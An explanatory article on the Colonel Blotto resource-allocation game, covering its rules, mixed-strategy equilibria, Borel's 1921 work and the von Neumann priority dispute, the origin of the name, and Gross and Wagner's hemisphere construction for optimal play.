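# The Colonel Blotto game: Borel's 1921 problem and its use in defence, elections and auctions

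## The rules of the game and why no fixed plan is safe

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. Both choose in secret and at the same time, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, when game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, hardly existed. Economists, political scientists and military analysts have since used the battlefields to represent hills to capture, voters to win over and objects at auction. The rules are simple, but playing well is hard, mainly because almost any single plan loses to some other plan that uses no more resources.

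### The rules

Two players, A and B, compete over n battlefields. A, the stronger player, has a budget of 1, and B has a budget b of at most 1, so b = 0.5 means that B has half of A's resources and b = 1 means that the two sides are equal. Battlefield i has value vᵢ for both players, and the values add up to 1. Each player chooses an allocation, which is a way of dividing the budget among the battlefields. A commits the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and B commits y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. These amounts cannot be negative, and each player's total cannot exceed their budget. In the classic version, players can divide their budgets as finely as they like, which suits money or working hours better than soldiers.

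The winner-takes-battlefield rule then decides each contest. The player with the larger commitment takes the battlefield's whole value, however small the margin, and the other player gets nothing for what they sent. Ties need a rule of their own. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, split the value of a tied battlefield equally, and A's payoff is then

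u(x, y) = v₁·h(x₁, y₁) + v₂·h(x₂, y₂) + … + vₙ·h(xₙ, yₙ),

where h(s, t) equals 1 if s > t, ½ if s = t, and 0 if s < t. B collects the rest, 1 − u(x, y). Whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes this a constant-sum game. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, kept score differently: a captured hill added its value to Blotto's total, a lost hill subtracted it, and a tied hill counted for nothing. With values that add up to 1, their total is 2u − 1, so the game is the same one on another scale.

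The tie rule rarely matters. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give every tie to one designated player and note that relaxing this convention leaves the fundamental results largely unchanged. The rule does matter in edge cases, such as when A has exactly n times B's budget. A can then match B's entire force on every battlefield at once, but can't exceed it everywhere, so if ties were split, B could send everything to one battlefield and win half its value. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, let A win ties in that case.

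The game also assumes that unspent resources are worth nothing, a rule Kovenock and Roberson call "use-it-or-lose-it". A player therefore never does worse by spending the whole budget, since adding the leftover to any battlefield cannot hurt. The assumption suits an army on the eve of battle better than it suits a business. In research races, lobbying and litigation, money a player holds back keeps its value, as Roberson and Kvasov (2010) point out in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*. Both sides can then gain by spending less, so the game is no longer constant-sum.

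### Every plan has an answer

When two players with equal budgets compete over three battlefields of equal value, the natural plan is to split the budget evenly, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An opponent who plays (1/2, 1/2, 0) loses the third battlefield but wins the other two, which gives them 2/3 of the value. But (1/2, 1/2, 0) is not safe either, because (0, 0.6, 0.4) beats it on the second and third battlefields.

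The same trick works against any fixed plan when the budgets are equal and the battlefields have equal value. Suppose B somehow learns A's allocation. B looks for the battlefield k where A is strongest and sends nothing there. That frees the amount xₖ, which B uses to top up everywhere else:

yᵢ = xᵢ + xₖ/(n − 1) for every battlefield other than k.

B's total comes to exactly 1, and B wins n − 1 of the n battlefields. A keeps a third of the value when there are three battlefields and a tenth when there are ten. *A Partial Solution to Continuous Blotto* (2017) describes the same result using soldiers: a colonel who knew the other's arrangement would win all but one front, each by a single soldier. The small margins don't matter because the winner of a battlefield takes its full value.

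With unequal budgets the two players exploit a known plan differently. If A learns B's allocation, A outbids it on every battlefield, spreading the surplus 1 − b over all of them, and B ends with nothing. If B learns A's allocation, B can do less, but never nothing so long as b is greater than 1/n. A's thinnest battlefield cannot hold more than 1/n, and B can take that one. So no pair of fixed plans is stable. Whatever plan B settles on, A's best answer leaves B empty-handed, and B would then do better by moving. Kovenock and Roberson give the general result for equally valued battlefields: fixed plans settle the game only when A has at least n times B's budget, in which case A wins everywhere and there is nothing left to analyse. (With just two equal battlefields and equal budgets the game is also trivial, since each side always ends with half.)

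A fixed plan can be safe when one object is valuable enough. Gross and Wagner showed that with three hills and equal forces, Blotto should send all his forces to the most valuable hill if it is worth at least as much as the other two together. *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks* (2014) extends this result to any number of objects, showing that with equal budgets, it is optimal to put the whole budget on an object worth at least half the total value. An opponent who does the same gets half the total value, and one who doesn't can win only the other objects, which together are worth at most half.

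B can anticipate a fixed plan even though the players choose in secret. If some argument shows that a particular allocation is the right one, an opponent who knows the rules can work through the same argument and prepare the counter-plan. Paarporn and Marden study random play for this reason, since any adversary who can anticipate a deterministic allocation can exploit it. The weakness also depends on the rule that the larger force wins a battlefield outright. Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, replace this rule with a lottery, in which a player's chance of winning a battlefield equals that player's share of all the resources committed there. Committing slightly more then raises the chance of winning only slightly, and when the players want as much total value as possible, each has a safe fixed plan, which is to divide resources in proportion to the battlefields'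 values.

### Choosing at random

Under the classic rule the remedy is to leave the choice of allocation partly to chance. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing an allocation at random with stated probabilities. If A uses the mixed strategy μ and B uses ν, the quantity that matters is A's average payoff,

u(μ, ν) = E[u(X, Y)],

where X and Y are the allocations that the two players happen to draw and E stands for the average over those draws.

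Choosing a plan at random raises the share of the value a player can guarantee. Suppose there are three equal battlefields and equal budgets, and consider the plans P = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), Q = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and R = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Q beats P on two battlefields out of three, R beats Q, and P beats R, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A always plays P and B knows this, B can hold A to 1/3 of the value. If A instead picks one of the three plans with equal chances, A is guaranteed 4/9, even if B knows the odds. One of B's best replies is (0.42, 0.42, 0.16), which wins two battlefields against P, one against Q and two against R, an average of 5/9 of the value. Mixtures over a much larger set of allocations raise A's guaranteed share to one half.

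One half is also the most A could hope to guarantee here, since B has the same budget and could copy whatever A does. The general idea is equilibrium: a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In symbols, (μ, ν) is an equilibrium if

u(x, ν) ≤ u(μ, ν) ≤ u(μ, y) for every allocation x open to A and every allocation y open to B.

The left-hand inequality means that A cannot do better against ν than by playing μ. The right-hand one means that B, who wants A's payoff to be low, cannot do better against μ than by playing ν. Checking single allocations is enough, because a random deviation earns an average of what single allocations earn.

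The number in the middle, u(μ, ν), is the value of the game. A player who wants security can reason as follows: assume that the opponent will discover the probabilities, though not the particular draw, and will answer as damagingly as possible; then choose the probabilities that make this worst case least bad. This is the minimax idea. In a two-player constant-sum game, both players' worst-case reasoning arrives at the same number,

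V = max over μ of [min over ν of u(μ, ν)] = min over ν of [max over μ of u(μ, ν)].

A can guarantee V on average and B can guarantee 1 − V, even if each knows the probabilities the other is using. John von Neumann's minimax theorem established this result, the minimax equality, for games with finitely many plans. The classic Blotto game has infinitely many allocations, and its payoff jumps wherever two commitments tie. Because there is no smallest winning margin, a player may be able to approach a best reply but never reach it. Bichler and Ghosh noticed that the general existence theorems some earlier papers relied on can fail to apply here, and proved the minimax equality for Blotto directly.

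### One battlefield at a time, one budget for all

A mixed strategy over divisions of a budget is a complicated object. The payoff formula makes it simpler, because it is a sum with one term for each battlefield, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another. If B plays at random, an allocation x therefore earns A on average

E[u(x, Y)] = Σ vᵢ · [P(Yᵢ < xᵢ) + ½·P(Yᵢ = xᵢ)],

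with the sum running over all the battlefields and P standing for probability. The only things about B's strategy that appear in this line are the probabilities of the amounts that B sends to each battlefield, looked at alone. These are the marginal distributions. Whether B tends to be strong on the first battlefield when weak on the second makes no difference to A's average.

The three plans above illustrate this. An equal mixture of P, Q and R gives every battlefield 0.1, 0.4 or 0.5 with equal chances. So does an equal mixture of the mirror-image plans (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), none of which is in the original set. Because the marginal distributions are identical, any opponent earns the same average against either mixture.

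The budget stops a player from treating the battlefields as separate games. Suppose the player drew 0.1, 0.4 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently for each of three battlefields. The total would average 1, the full budget, but it would exceed the budget in 11 of the 27 possible outcomes and fall short in 10. Roberson and Kvasov treat this connection between battlefields as a constraint on the player, not as a source of profit in itself. The player wants a good distribution of amounts for each battlefield, called a marginal distribution, and must then find a coupling, a way of drawing all the amounts together that preserves these distributions and always spends exactly the budget. Sometimes no such coupling exists. The General Lotto game avoids this difficulty by requiring only that the budget hold on average, so theorists often solve it first.

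### Total value or a majority

So far, the players have tried to win as much battlefield value as possible on average, which is the total-value objective. A party fighting for seats in a legislature, or a general who must win the war but cares little about the margin, may instead have a majority objective. This means winning more than half of the battlefields, or more than half of the total value if battlefields differ in value, with no extra reward for a larger margin.

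With three equal battlefields and equal budgets, maximizing the average number of battlefields won also maximizes the probability of winning a majority. Young (1978) explains why in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*. If there are no ties, neither player can win all three battlefields, so each wins one or two. The average number won is therefore 1 plus the probability of winning a majority. This argument fails if one side has a larger budget and might win all three.

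A fixed plan also fails with more battlefields. In *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues (2015) work through a case with five, one worth 3 points and four worth 1 point each, where both players have 7 units. If the aim is to win the most total value, a player does well to choose the amount for the large battlefield at random, uniformly between 0 and 6, and the amount for each small one uniformly between 0 and 2, linking the choices so that they always add up to 7. Each unit the opponent places within those ranges then wins half a point on average, whichever battlefield it goes to, so the opponent cannot expect more than 3.5 of the 7 points.

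Now let the opponent reply with (5, 2, 0, 0, 0). The reply wins the first small battlefield for certain and the large one five times in six. On average that is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 points, an even result, and a player who counts total value has nothing to worry about. But one small battlefield and the large one together make 4 points out of 7, a majority, and the reply secures it five times in six. A strategy that is perfectly safe under one objective loses badly under the other. (The reply is no safe plan either; an opponent who expected it could play 5.5 on the large battlefield and 0.5 on each of the three that it leaves empty.)

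The two objectives also call for different average spending. The total-value strategy puts 3/7 of the budget, about 43 per cent, on the large battlefield. For the majority version, Young approximated the equilibrium by computer, and Montero and colleagues report the resulting figure as roughly 56 per cent. Duffy and Matros also find a gap under their lottery rule. With the same five values and equal budgets, they derive 3/7 for total value and 7/11, about 64 per cent, for a majority. The large battlefield gets more than its proportional share in the majority version because whoever holds it needs only one of the four others to win.

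Majority games are harder to solve, in large part because the marginal distributions, which describe each battlefield separately, do not determine a player's chance of winning a majority. Suppose there are five equal battlefields. A player who wins all five with probability 1/2 and none otherwise averages 2.5 wins, as does a player who wins exactly three with probability 5/6 and none otherwise. But the first wins a majority with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 5/6, so a player can no longer add up the contests one by one. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2024), in *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, proved that under the majority objective, no algorithm can find even the best reply to a known mixed strategy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is false. Such algorithms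 do exist under the total-value objective.

### What counts as a battlefield

The payoff formula doesn't refer to land or soldiers, so the word "battlefield" fits any setting where two sides divide limited resources among several contests and the larger commitment wins each one. Gross and Wagner's battlefields are hills, and the commitment is force. Young's are legislators, each of whom votes for whichever of two lobbyists offers the larger bribe, and a legislator's value can be the number of votes he or she controls. In an auction, the battlefields are objects for sale and the commitments are bids. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński's title refers to "chopstick auctions", in which a bidder gets no benefit without winning more than half of the objects, as in the majority objective. Paarporn and Marden add websites that a defender must protect against hackers and regions where rival firms buy advertising.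 The word fits some cases better than others. A voter who already leans towards one party before either has spent anything does not simply go to the higher offer, and a hill may matter more to the people living on it than to the army below.

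## Borel's 1921 note and how the game got its name

Borel came to the game from probability theory. Mathematicians had long used card games to practise calculating odds, but in many card games the odds depend on how the opponent plays as well as on the deal. In baccarat, for example, a player must decide whether to draw another card without seeing the banker's hand. *Bertrand's analysis of baccarat* (2021) traces Borel's interest in such games to an 1888 study by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Bertrand almost certainly took the results, without saying so, from an 1881 paper by Albert Badoureau. Other forerunners also studied single games. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) mentions James Waldegrave on the card game le Her and Ernst Zermelo on chess. Borel wanted a general theory of games, and he began it with a five-page note in the *Comptes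 Rendus*, the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences, in December 1921.

### The search for a best method

Borel considered a symmetric game, one that gives both players the same options and the same prospects. Each player picks a *méthode de jeu*, or method of play, from a finite list C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. A method is a complete plan, fixing in advance what the player will do in every situation that can arise. Game theorists now call it a pure strategy, and in a Blotto game it is simply an allocation. Once A has chosen Cᵢ and B has chosen Cₖ, only luck remains, so each player has a definite probability of winning. Borel wrote these probabilities as

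a = ½ + αᵢₖ for A, and b = ½ + αₖᵢ for B.

The number αᵢₖ is the edge that Cᵢ has over Cₖ. It lies between −½ and ½, and because the two probabilities add up to 1,

αᵢₖ + αₖᵢ = 0.

Mathematicians call a table of such numbers skew-symmetric, because the first method's edge over the second is the negative of the second's edge over the first, and no method has an edge over itself.

Borel then asked whether a best method exists. Kjeldsen finds it unclear what Borel meant by "best". A method that gave at least an even chance of winning against every other would surely qualify, but many games have none. So Borel let a player choose among methods at random, which is now called a mixed strategy, and looked for probabilities that would keep the chance of winning at one half whatever the opponent did.

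With three methods the search always succeeds. If one method does at least as well as each of the others, A can play it. Otherwise the methods beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors: C₁ has an edge p over C₂, C₂ has an edge q over C₃, and C₃ has an edge r over C₁. A then plays C₁, C₂ and C₃ with probabilities in the ratio q : r : p, so each method's weight is the edge between the other two. Against C₁, for example, A loses p with weight r and gains r with weight p, so the two cancel. The same happens against C₂ and C₃. If p, q and r are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, A plays the three methods with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

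Finding a mixture is harder with longer lists of methods. Borel worked only with odd numbers of methods, because the determinant of a skew-symmetric table with an odd number of rows is always zero. This means some set of weights, not all zero, cancels A's edge against every method at once. But some of the weights may be negative, and so can't be used as probabilities. Nakayama, in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, credits Borel with another technique that helps in such cases, discarding inferior methods in stages before looking for a mixture.

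In 1921 Borel expected that a safe mixture would not always exist in games with more than three methods. By 1923 he had found that one always existed for five methods, and he thought the same was probably true for seven but not for larger numbers. In a chapter of his 1924 book on probability he changed αᵢₖ from an edge in the chance of winning to a sum of money that B pays A, and asked whether A could always avoid losing money on average. His expectation stayed the same. He first left the question open in a 1926 note, which set out both possibilities, that a safe mixture always exists and that it sometimes does not. A short note on "the general theory of play" followed in 1927.

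If Borel's doubt had been right, some large symmetric games would have had no safe way to play. Whatever probabilities A chose, B could have found a reply that won more than half the time. The historian Luca Dell'Aglio connects the doubt with Borel's remarks about psychology. Borel thought that the player who better observed the other would have an advantage, whereas a safe mixture makes such insight useless. Kjeldsen isn't convinced, since in the cases of three and five methods Borel was looking for a mixture that would protect a player from a better psychologist. She attributes the difference from later work to Borel's approach. He studied one player's mixture at a time and never considered both players choosing their mixtures independently and simultaneously. His one-sided question suited a symmetric game, where neither side can hope to guarantee more than an even result, but it didn't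 give him a way to prove that a player can always guarantee that result.

### Three numbers that add up to one

The English title of the 1921 note is "The Theory of Play and Integral Equations with Skew Symmetric Kernels". Integral equations arise when the methods form a continuum instead of a list. The table of edges then becomes a function α(x, y) of two methods, called a kernel, with α(x, y) = −α(y, x), and integrals replace sums. The game that grew into Colonel Blotto has such a continuum because each method is a set of three numbers that can vary continuously.

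Later writers disagree about how Borel scored it. The most exact description comes from Sobolev (1970), in *On a game of Borel*. Each player chooses three numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. If the players choose (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (y₁, y₂, y₃), the payoff to the first is

H = sign of (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂)(y₃ − x₃).

Under this formula, a player wins by having the larger number in two of the three places. Both triples add up to 1, so the three differences add up to zero and can't all have the same sign. If the first player has the larger number in two places, two of the differences are negative, the product of all three is positive, and H = 1. If the second player is ahead in two places, H = −1. Weinstein's *Two notes on the blotto game* describes the classic game in the same way.

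Young describes Borel's example as a problem of defence, in which an aggressor attacks three "points" and both sides deploy equal forces. Young allows the aggressor either the total-value or the majority objective. Roberson and Kvasov give only the total-value objective, with all contests valued equally. Each player's payoff is the proportion of contests won, and there can be any finite number of contests. Sobolev's formula uses the majority objective instead.

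With three battlefields and equal budgets, the disagreement doesn't affect how anyone should play, because each side wins one or two battlefields and the two aims coincide. Young's argument doesn't cover ties, but it still holds if each side gets half of a tied battlefield. For example, if A plays (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and B plays (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), they tie on the first battlefield and each win one of the other two, which is a draw under one rule and an equal share under the other.

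With more battlefields, maximising total value and winning a majority become different aims, and Borel's example can be extended with either one. According to Young, the statistician John Tukey and others extended the total-value aim to points of unequal weight, and this became the Colonel Blotto game. Young's own lobbying game extends the majority aim.

### Von Neumann's theorem and the 1938 book

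Von Neumann answered Borel's question about finite games in 1928. His idea of a game covered roulette, chess, baccarat, bridge and almost any event in which people's choices affect one another. He reduced these to a common form, in which each player picks one complete plan without knowing what the others have picked. He also replaced chance events with their average results. For two players whose gains add up to zero, he then proved the minimax equality for any finite number of plans. In a symmetric game the value is zero, so each player always has a mixture of plans that at least breaks even on average against any reply, including in games with seven or more plans.

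Historians have asked whether von Neumann took the idea from Borel, and the dates suggest, though they don't prove, that he didn't. He lectured on his theory in Göttingen in December 1926 and sent the paper to a journal in July 1927. He had a short note on it presented to the Academy in Paris only in May 1928, shortly before the paper appeared. He wrote that someone had drawn his attention to Borel's notes while he was correcting the proofs. Kjeldsen finds this believable. Someone who had known of Borel's work all along and worried about priority would hardly have waited more than a year before sending a note to Paris.

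Borel published nothing more on games for about ten years. Kjeldsen thinks he lost interest once von Neumann had proved the theorem. He was also busy with politics. According to MacTutor, he sat in the French parliament from 1924 to 1936 and served as minister of the navy in 1925. But politics can't be the whole explanation, since he wrote the 1926 and 1927 notes while he was a deputy.

Borel returned to the subject in 1938 with the mathematician Jean Ville, in a volume on games of chance. The volume belonged to a large treatise on probability that Borel directed, a project that Bustamante, Cléry and Mazliak (2015) date to 1921–1939 in *Le Traité du calcul des probabilités et de ses applications*. The 1938 volume contained a solution to the three-number game, a rule for drawing the three numbers at random with the help of a disk. Von Neumann's theorem could not supply this rule, because it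 covered only finite lists of plans and, even for those, proved that a safe mixture exists without describing it.

Borel's chapter on games leaves out von Neumann's theorem, an omission that Robert Leonard, a historian of game theory, calls deliberate. The theorem appears elsewhere in the volume, in a separate note by Ville, who gave it a new proof, the first to use only algebra. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who was writing a book on games with von Neumann, came across Ville's note by chance in a library at Princeton. In his diary for Christmas Eve 1941, he wrote that von Neumann had not known of the note and was already finding simpler proofs of his own. Ville's note led them to include a proof in the same elementary style in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that established the field.

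### The quarrel of 1953

By then most writers traced game theory to von Neumann's 1928 paper. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet had come to probability late and missed Borel's notes when they appeared. When he later read them, he concluded that Borel had been the true "initiator" of the subject, and he had the statistician L. J. Savage translate three of them into English. Econometrica published the translations in January 1953 with an introduction and a commentary by Fréchet, followed by an exchange between von Neumann and Fréchet. According to Savage, von Neumann was very angry when he learned what Fréchet had written.

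Fréchet based part of his case on priority. Borel had introduced methods of play and random choice among them, had seen that the crucial question was whether a safe mixture exists for any number of methods, and had proved that one does for three and for five. Fréchet also argued that it mattered little that Borel had not proved the general theorem, because mathematicians such as Hermann Minkowski and Gyula Farkas had proved equivalent results about systems of linear inequalities long before. In his view, von Neumann had "simply entered an open door" by proving it.

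Von Neumann conceded that Borel had been the first to introduce pure and mixed strategies, but denied that this amounted to a theory, because Borel had neither proved the minimax theorem nor guessed that it was true. In von Neumann's view, "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem", and he had thought nothing worth publishing until he had proved it. He added that the theorem's link with linear inequalities looked obvious only to people who had learned the subject after 1944, when he and Morgenstern had made a point of showing it.

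The record supports von Neumann on this last point. Kjeldsen found no system of linear inequalities in his 1928 proof. Von Neumann first mentioned the connection in 1937, in a paper on economic growth, and called it odd. If he took nine years to notice it himself, it can't have been very obvious. His claim that Borel had not even guessed the result is a little harsher than the evidence allows. Borel did expect the opposite for years, but by 1926 he had left the matter open. He listed the positive possibility first, which Fréchet took as a sign that he was changing his mind. The rest of the quarrel is about whether the founder of a theory is the person who asks its central question or the one who answers it, which can't be settled by dates.

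### Who was Colonel Blotto?

Neither the notes nor the quarrel involved a colonel. The name may be older than the June 1950 memorandum that many accounts credit for it, which Gross and Wagner wrote for RAND, a research organization then working for the US Air Force. Gross and Wagner begin with "Colonel Blotto and the enemy" as if readers already knew him, and they don't explain the name. They also don't mention Borel or anyone else who had worked on the problem.

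The name was in print at least a year earlier. Tukey published a short abstract, "A Problem of Strategy", in *Econometrica* in 1949, and that year he and the journalist John McDonald wrote about Blotto in the business magazine *Fortune*. Engelsberg Ideas' *John McDonald* credits McDonald with a key role in shaping mid-twentieth-century thinking about strategy, so the article probably spread the name well beyond mathematicians. Tukey didn't claim to have invented the colonel either. Grometstein and Shoham (1989) found in *Colonel Richard's Game* that his abstract treats Blotto as someone the reader should already know.

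A reference in a 1962 paper leads back to *The Week-End Problems Book* by Hubert Phillips, a British puzzle writer who used the pen name Caliban. In its Problem 26, Colonel Blotto faces four mountain fortresses occupied by three enemy units, but he doesn't know how the units are distributed. He commands four units and must order them at once to occupy one or more of the fortresses. He scores for the enemy units he overcomes and the fortresses he captures. "Blotto" was British slang for drunk.

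Phillips's puzzle is a different problem from Borel's. Borel's players have equal budgets that they can divide as finely as they like, while the colonel has four whole units against three. Players in Phillips's puzzle also score points for defeated units, which they don't in Borel's game. The name therefore seems to come from a British book of weekend puzzles, and the mathematics from the proceedings of the French Academy.

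The date of the puzzle is less certain than its author. The chess historian Edward Winter dates the book to 1932, and Grometstein and Shoham give 1933. Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, says the colonel first appeared in "Caliban's Weekend Book of 1924". The early 1930s are much more likely, because Winter describes the book's contents in detail, including a 29-page chapter of chess problems, and Grometstein and Shoham give the puzzle's number and page. Washburn's date may come from a mix-up with *The Week-End Book*, a miscellany that Phillips's publisher, the Nonesuch Press, released in 1924.

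In a 1959 textbook, the mathematician Samuel Karlin named Blotto's opponent Captain Kije, perhaps after Sergei Prokofiev's *Lieutenant Kijé* suite, though Grometstein and Shoham could not establish whether Karlin had borrowed the name or made it up. It is also unclear who first named Borel's game after Colonel Blotto. Tukey may have read Phillips himself, but he expected his readers to recognize Blotto, so the name may already have been circulating among mathematicians or military analysts before any of them used it in a journal.

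## Optimal play when the two sides are equal

When the two budgets are equal, the value of the game is one half, so each player needs a mixed strategy that secures that half against every reply. Jayanti (2021) recounts in *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* that 17 years passed between Borel's 1921 problem and Borel and Ville's 1938 solution for three equal battlefields, and another dozen before Gross and Wagner went further. Gross and Wagner described their solution with a picture instead of formulas, and the picture is still the easiest way to understand it.

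### A point dropped from a hemisphere

Every way of dividing a budget among three equal battlefields corresponds to a point P in an equilateral triangle. Lines from P to the three corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, each with one side of the original as its base. Each side represents a battlefield, and that battlefield's share of the budget equals its small triangle's share of the area. A point at the centre gives an even split, and a point at a corner puts the whole budget on the battlefield represented by the opposite side.

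Choosing P evenly over the whole triangle doesn't work. The amount on a given battlefield would then fall below y with probability 1 − (1 − y)², so an opponent who simply played (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would win each battlefield with probability 5/9. The draws leave too many battlefields thinly held. Gross and Wagner choose P like this:

1. Draw the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle.
2. Raise a hemisphere on that circle, like a dome on a round floor.
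3. Choose a point on the dome at random, with equal areas of the surface equally likely.
4. Drop the point straight down to the floor. Where it lands is P.

Suppose the circle has radius 1, which makes the triangle 3 units high. A random point on the dome has a height that is uniform between 0 and 1, and a uniformly random compass direction. Say the height comes out as 0.6 and the direction as 40 degrees away from the line that runs from the centre straight to the first side. Then P lies √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 from the centre, and its distances from the three sides are

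1 − 0.8·cos 40° = 0.39, 1 − 0.8·cos 80° = 0.86, 1 − 0.8·cos 160° = 1.75.

The distances add up to 3. The small triangles have equal bases, so their areas are proportional to these distances. The player therefore commits 0.13, 0.29 and 0.58 of the budget to the three battlefields. An opponent who split the budget evenly would win the first two battlefields this time and lose the third.

### Why no reply averages more than half

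The proof uses a result that goes back to Archimedes. If two parallel planes a distance t apart cut a sphere of radius r, the area of the surface between them is 2πrt, wherever they cut it. When the planes are vertical and parallel to one side of the triangle, half of that area, πrt, lies on the dome. The dome's total area is 2πr², so the random point falls between the planes with probability t/(2r). The distance from P to that side is therefore uniform between 0 and 2r. Since the triangle is 3r high, the amount committed to each battlefield is uniform between 0 and 2/3 of the budget.

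Suppose an opponent commits y to one battlefield. If y is at most 2/3, the opponent wins it with probability 3y/2. If y is larger, the opponent wins for certain, but then 3y/2 is more than 1. In both cases the probability is at most 3y/2, and the average number of battlefields won is at most

(3/2)·(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) ≤ 3/2,

because the opponent cannot spend more than 1 in total. That is half of the three battlefields. No fixed reply does better and so no random one does either. If both players use the hemisphere, neither can gain by changing.

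The proof also shows that an opponent who spends the whole budget and puts no more than 2/3 of it on any one battlefield averages exactly 1.5 wins. Putting more than 2/3 on one battlefield does worse. For example, (0.8, 0.2, 0) wins the first battlefield for certain and the second with probability 0.3, an average of 1.3. The hemisphere strategy protects a player against exploitation but does not take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against someone who always splits evenly, it still averages only half the battlefields, while (1/2, 1/2, 0) would win two out of three every time.

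The dome's shape also explains why near-even splits are rare. It is steep near the rim, and a steep patch covers less floor than a flat patch of the same area, so the dropped points cluster near the edge of the circle. Half of them land in the outermost quarter of the circle's area. None land outside the circle, which takes up about 60 per cent of the triangle.

### Unequal values

The same construction works when the three battlefields have different values. The player draws a triangle whose sides are proportional to the values, inscribes a circle, and continues as before. The distance from P to each side is again uniform between 0 and 2r. If the side lengths v₁, v₂ and v₃ sum to 1, the small triangle on side i has an area uniform between 0 and vᵢr, and the whole triangle has area r/2. The amount committed to battlefield i is therefore uniform between 0 and 2vᵢ.

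An opponent who commits yᵢ wins battlefield i with probability at most yᵢ/(2vᵢ), which is worth at most

vᵢ · yᵢ/(2vᵢ) = yᵢ/2.

The values cancel, so the opponent gains at most half a unit of value per unit of budget spent on any battlefield, and at most 1/2 in total. If the values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, for example, the player never commits more than 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and on average commits 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Average spending matches value, as it does under Duffy and Matros's lottery rule, but here a player who committed exactly those amounts every time could be beaten by an opponent who anticipated them.

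The triangle exists only if no battlefield is worth more than the other two together. If one is, everything goes there, as the first section explained. The switch is abrupt. A battlefield worth 0.49 gets 49 per cent of the budget on average, and one worth 0.51 gets all of it. (At exactly one half both ways of playing are optimal.)

### More than three battlefields

For n battlefields of equal value, Gross and Wagner replace the triangle with a regular polygon of n sides. The player inscribes a circle in it, picks a random point on the hemisphere above the circle, projects that point down onto the polygon, and divides the budget in proportion to its distances from the n sides. Each distance is uniform between 0 and 2r, as before, and the distances add up to nr, so the amount sent to each battlefield is uniform between 0 and 2/n. An opponent who commits y to a battlefield wins it with probability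 at most ny/2, and so wins at most n/2 battlefields on average.

The polygon links the amounts placed on different battlefields. With four battlefields it is a square, and a point's distances from two opposite sides always add up to the same total, so the amounts on battlefields 1 and 3 always come to half the budget. An opponent who knows the method can't exploit this, because both players commit everything at once and the opponent's average payoff depends only on the marginal distributions. A player with an even number of equal battlefields can do without the geometry and pair them off, giving one of each pair a random amount x between 0 and 2/n and the other 2/n − x.

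Gross's sequel of the same year, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, treats unequal values and gives a method for the general equal-budget case. Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, credit Gross with the first solution that covers both more than three battlefields and unequal values. Bichler and Ghosh use a grouping step to reduce the general case to a triangle. Provided no battlefield is worth more than half the total, a player can sort them into at most three bundles, none worth more than half. The player then treats each bundle as one battlefield, draws its total with the hemisphere, and divides that total among its battlefields in proportion to value. Each battlefield's amount is then uniform between 0 and 2vᵢ, and the proof above applies unchanged.

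The game in the first section has one battlefield worth 3 points and four worth 1 point each. The large battlefield can be one bundle and the small ones can form two more, each a pair, which gives a triangle with sides 3, 2 and 2. With 7 units to allocate, this grouping gives the same ranges as Montero and colleagues' example.

Bundling makes the amounts within a bundle rise and fall together. Thomas (2018), in *N-dimensional Blotto game with heterogeneous battlefield values*, instead gives each battlefield its own side of an irregular polygon, with side lengths proportional to the values. The method needs a circle that touches every side, and for many sets of values no such polygon exists. The point where the circle touches a side divides it into two pieces, and the two pieces that meet at a corner are equally long. No side can therefore be longer than its two neighbours combined, which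 rules out the values 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 in any order. When the number of sides is even, the equal pieces also mean that alternate sides must have the same total length as the remaining sides, so the player has to split the battlefields into two groups with equal numbers and equal total values. Thomas therefore connects the method with the partitioning of whole numbers, a well-studied problem in combinatorics.

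The order of the sides matters, and a long list of values usually offers many orders to try. The 2008 electoral votes of the fifty American states and Washington, D.C., can be put in an order that works, with California's 55 between Texas's 34 and New York's 31. Thomas simulated draws from such polygons and found that spending per unit of value varied more across battlefields, and depended more strongly on their values, than earlier work had suggested.

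### Hexagons, snowflakes and a coin

Gross and Wagner found a second solution for three equal battlefields besides the hemisphere. It uses a regular hexagon inside the triangle, with corners at the six orderings of (2/3, 1/3, 0). The hexagon contains exactly the allocations that put at most 2/3 on any battlefield. The player picks a point in it at random, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at the centre to the same value everywhere on the edge. One way to do this is to pick a point uniformly at random on the edge and move it straight towards the centre until its distance from the centre is s times what it was, where s is the largest of three independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

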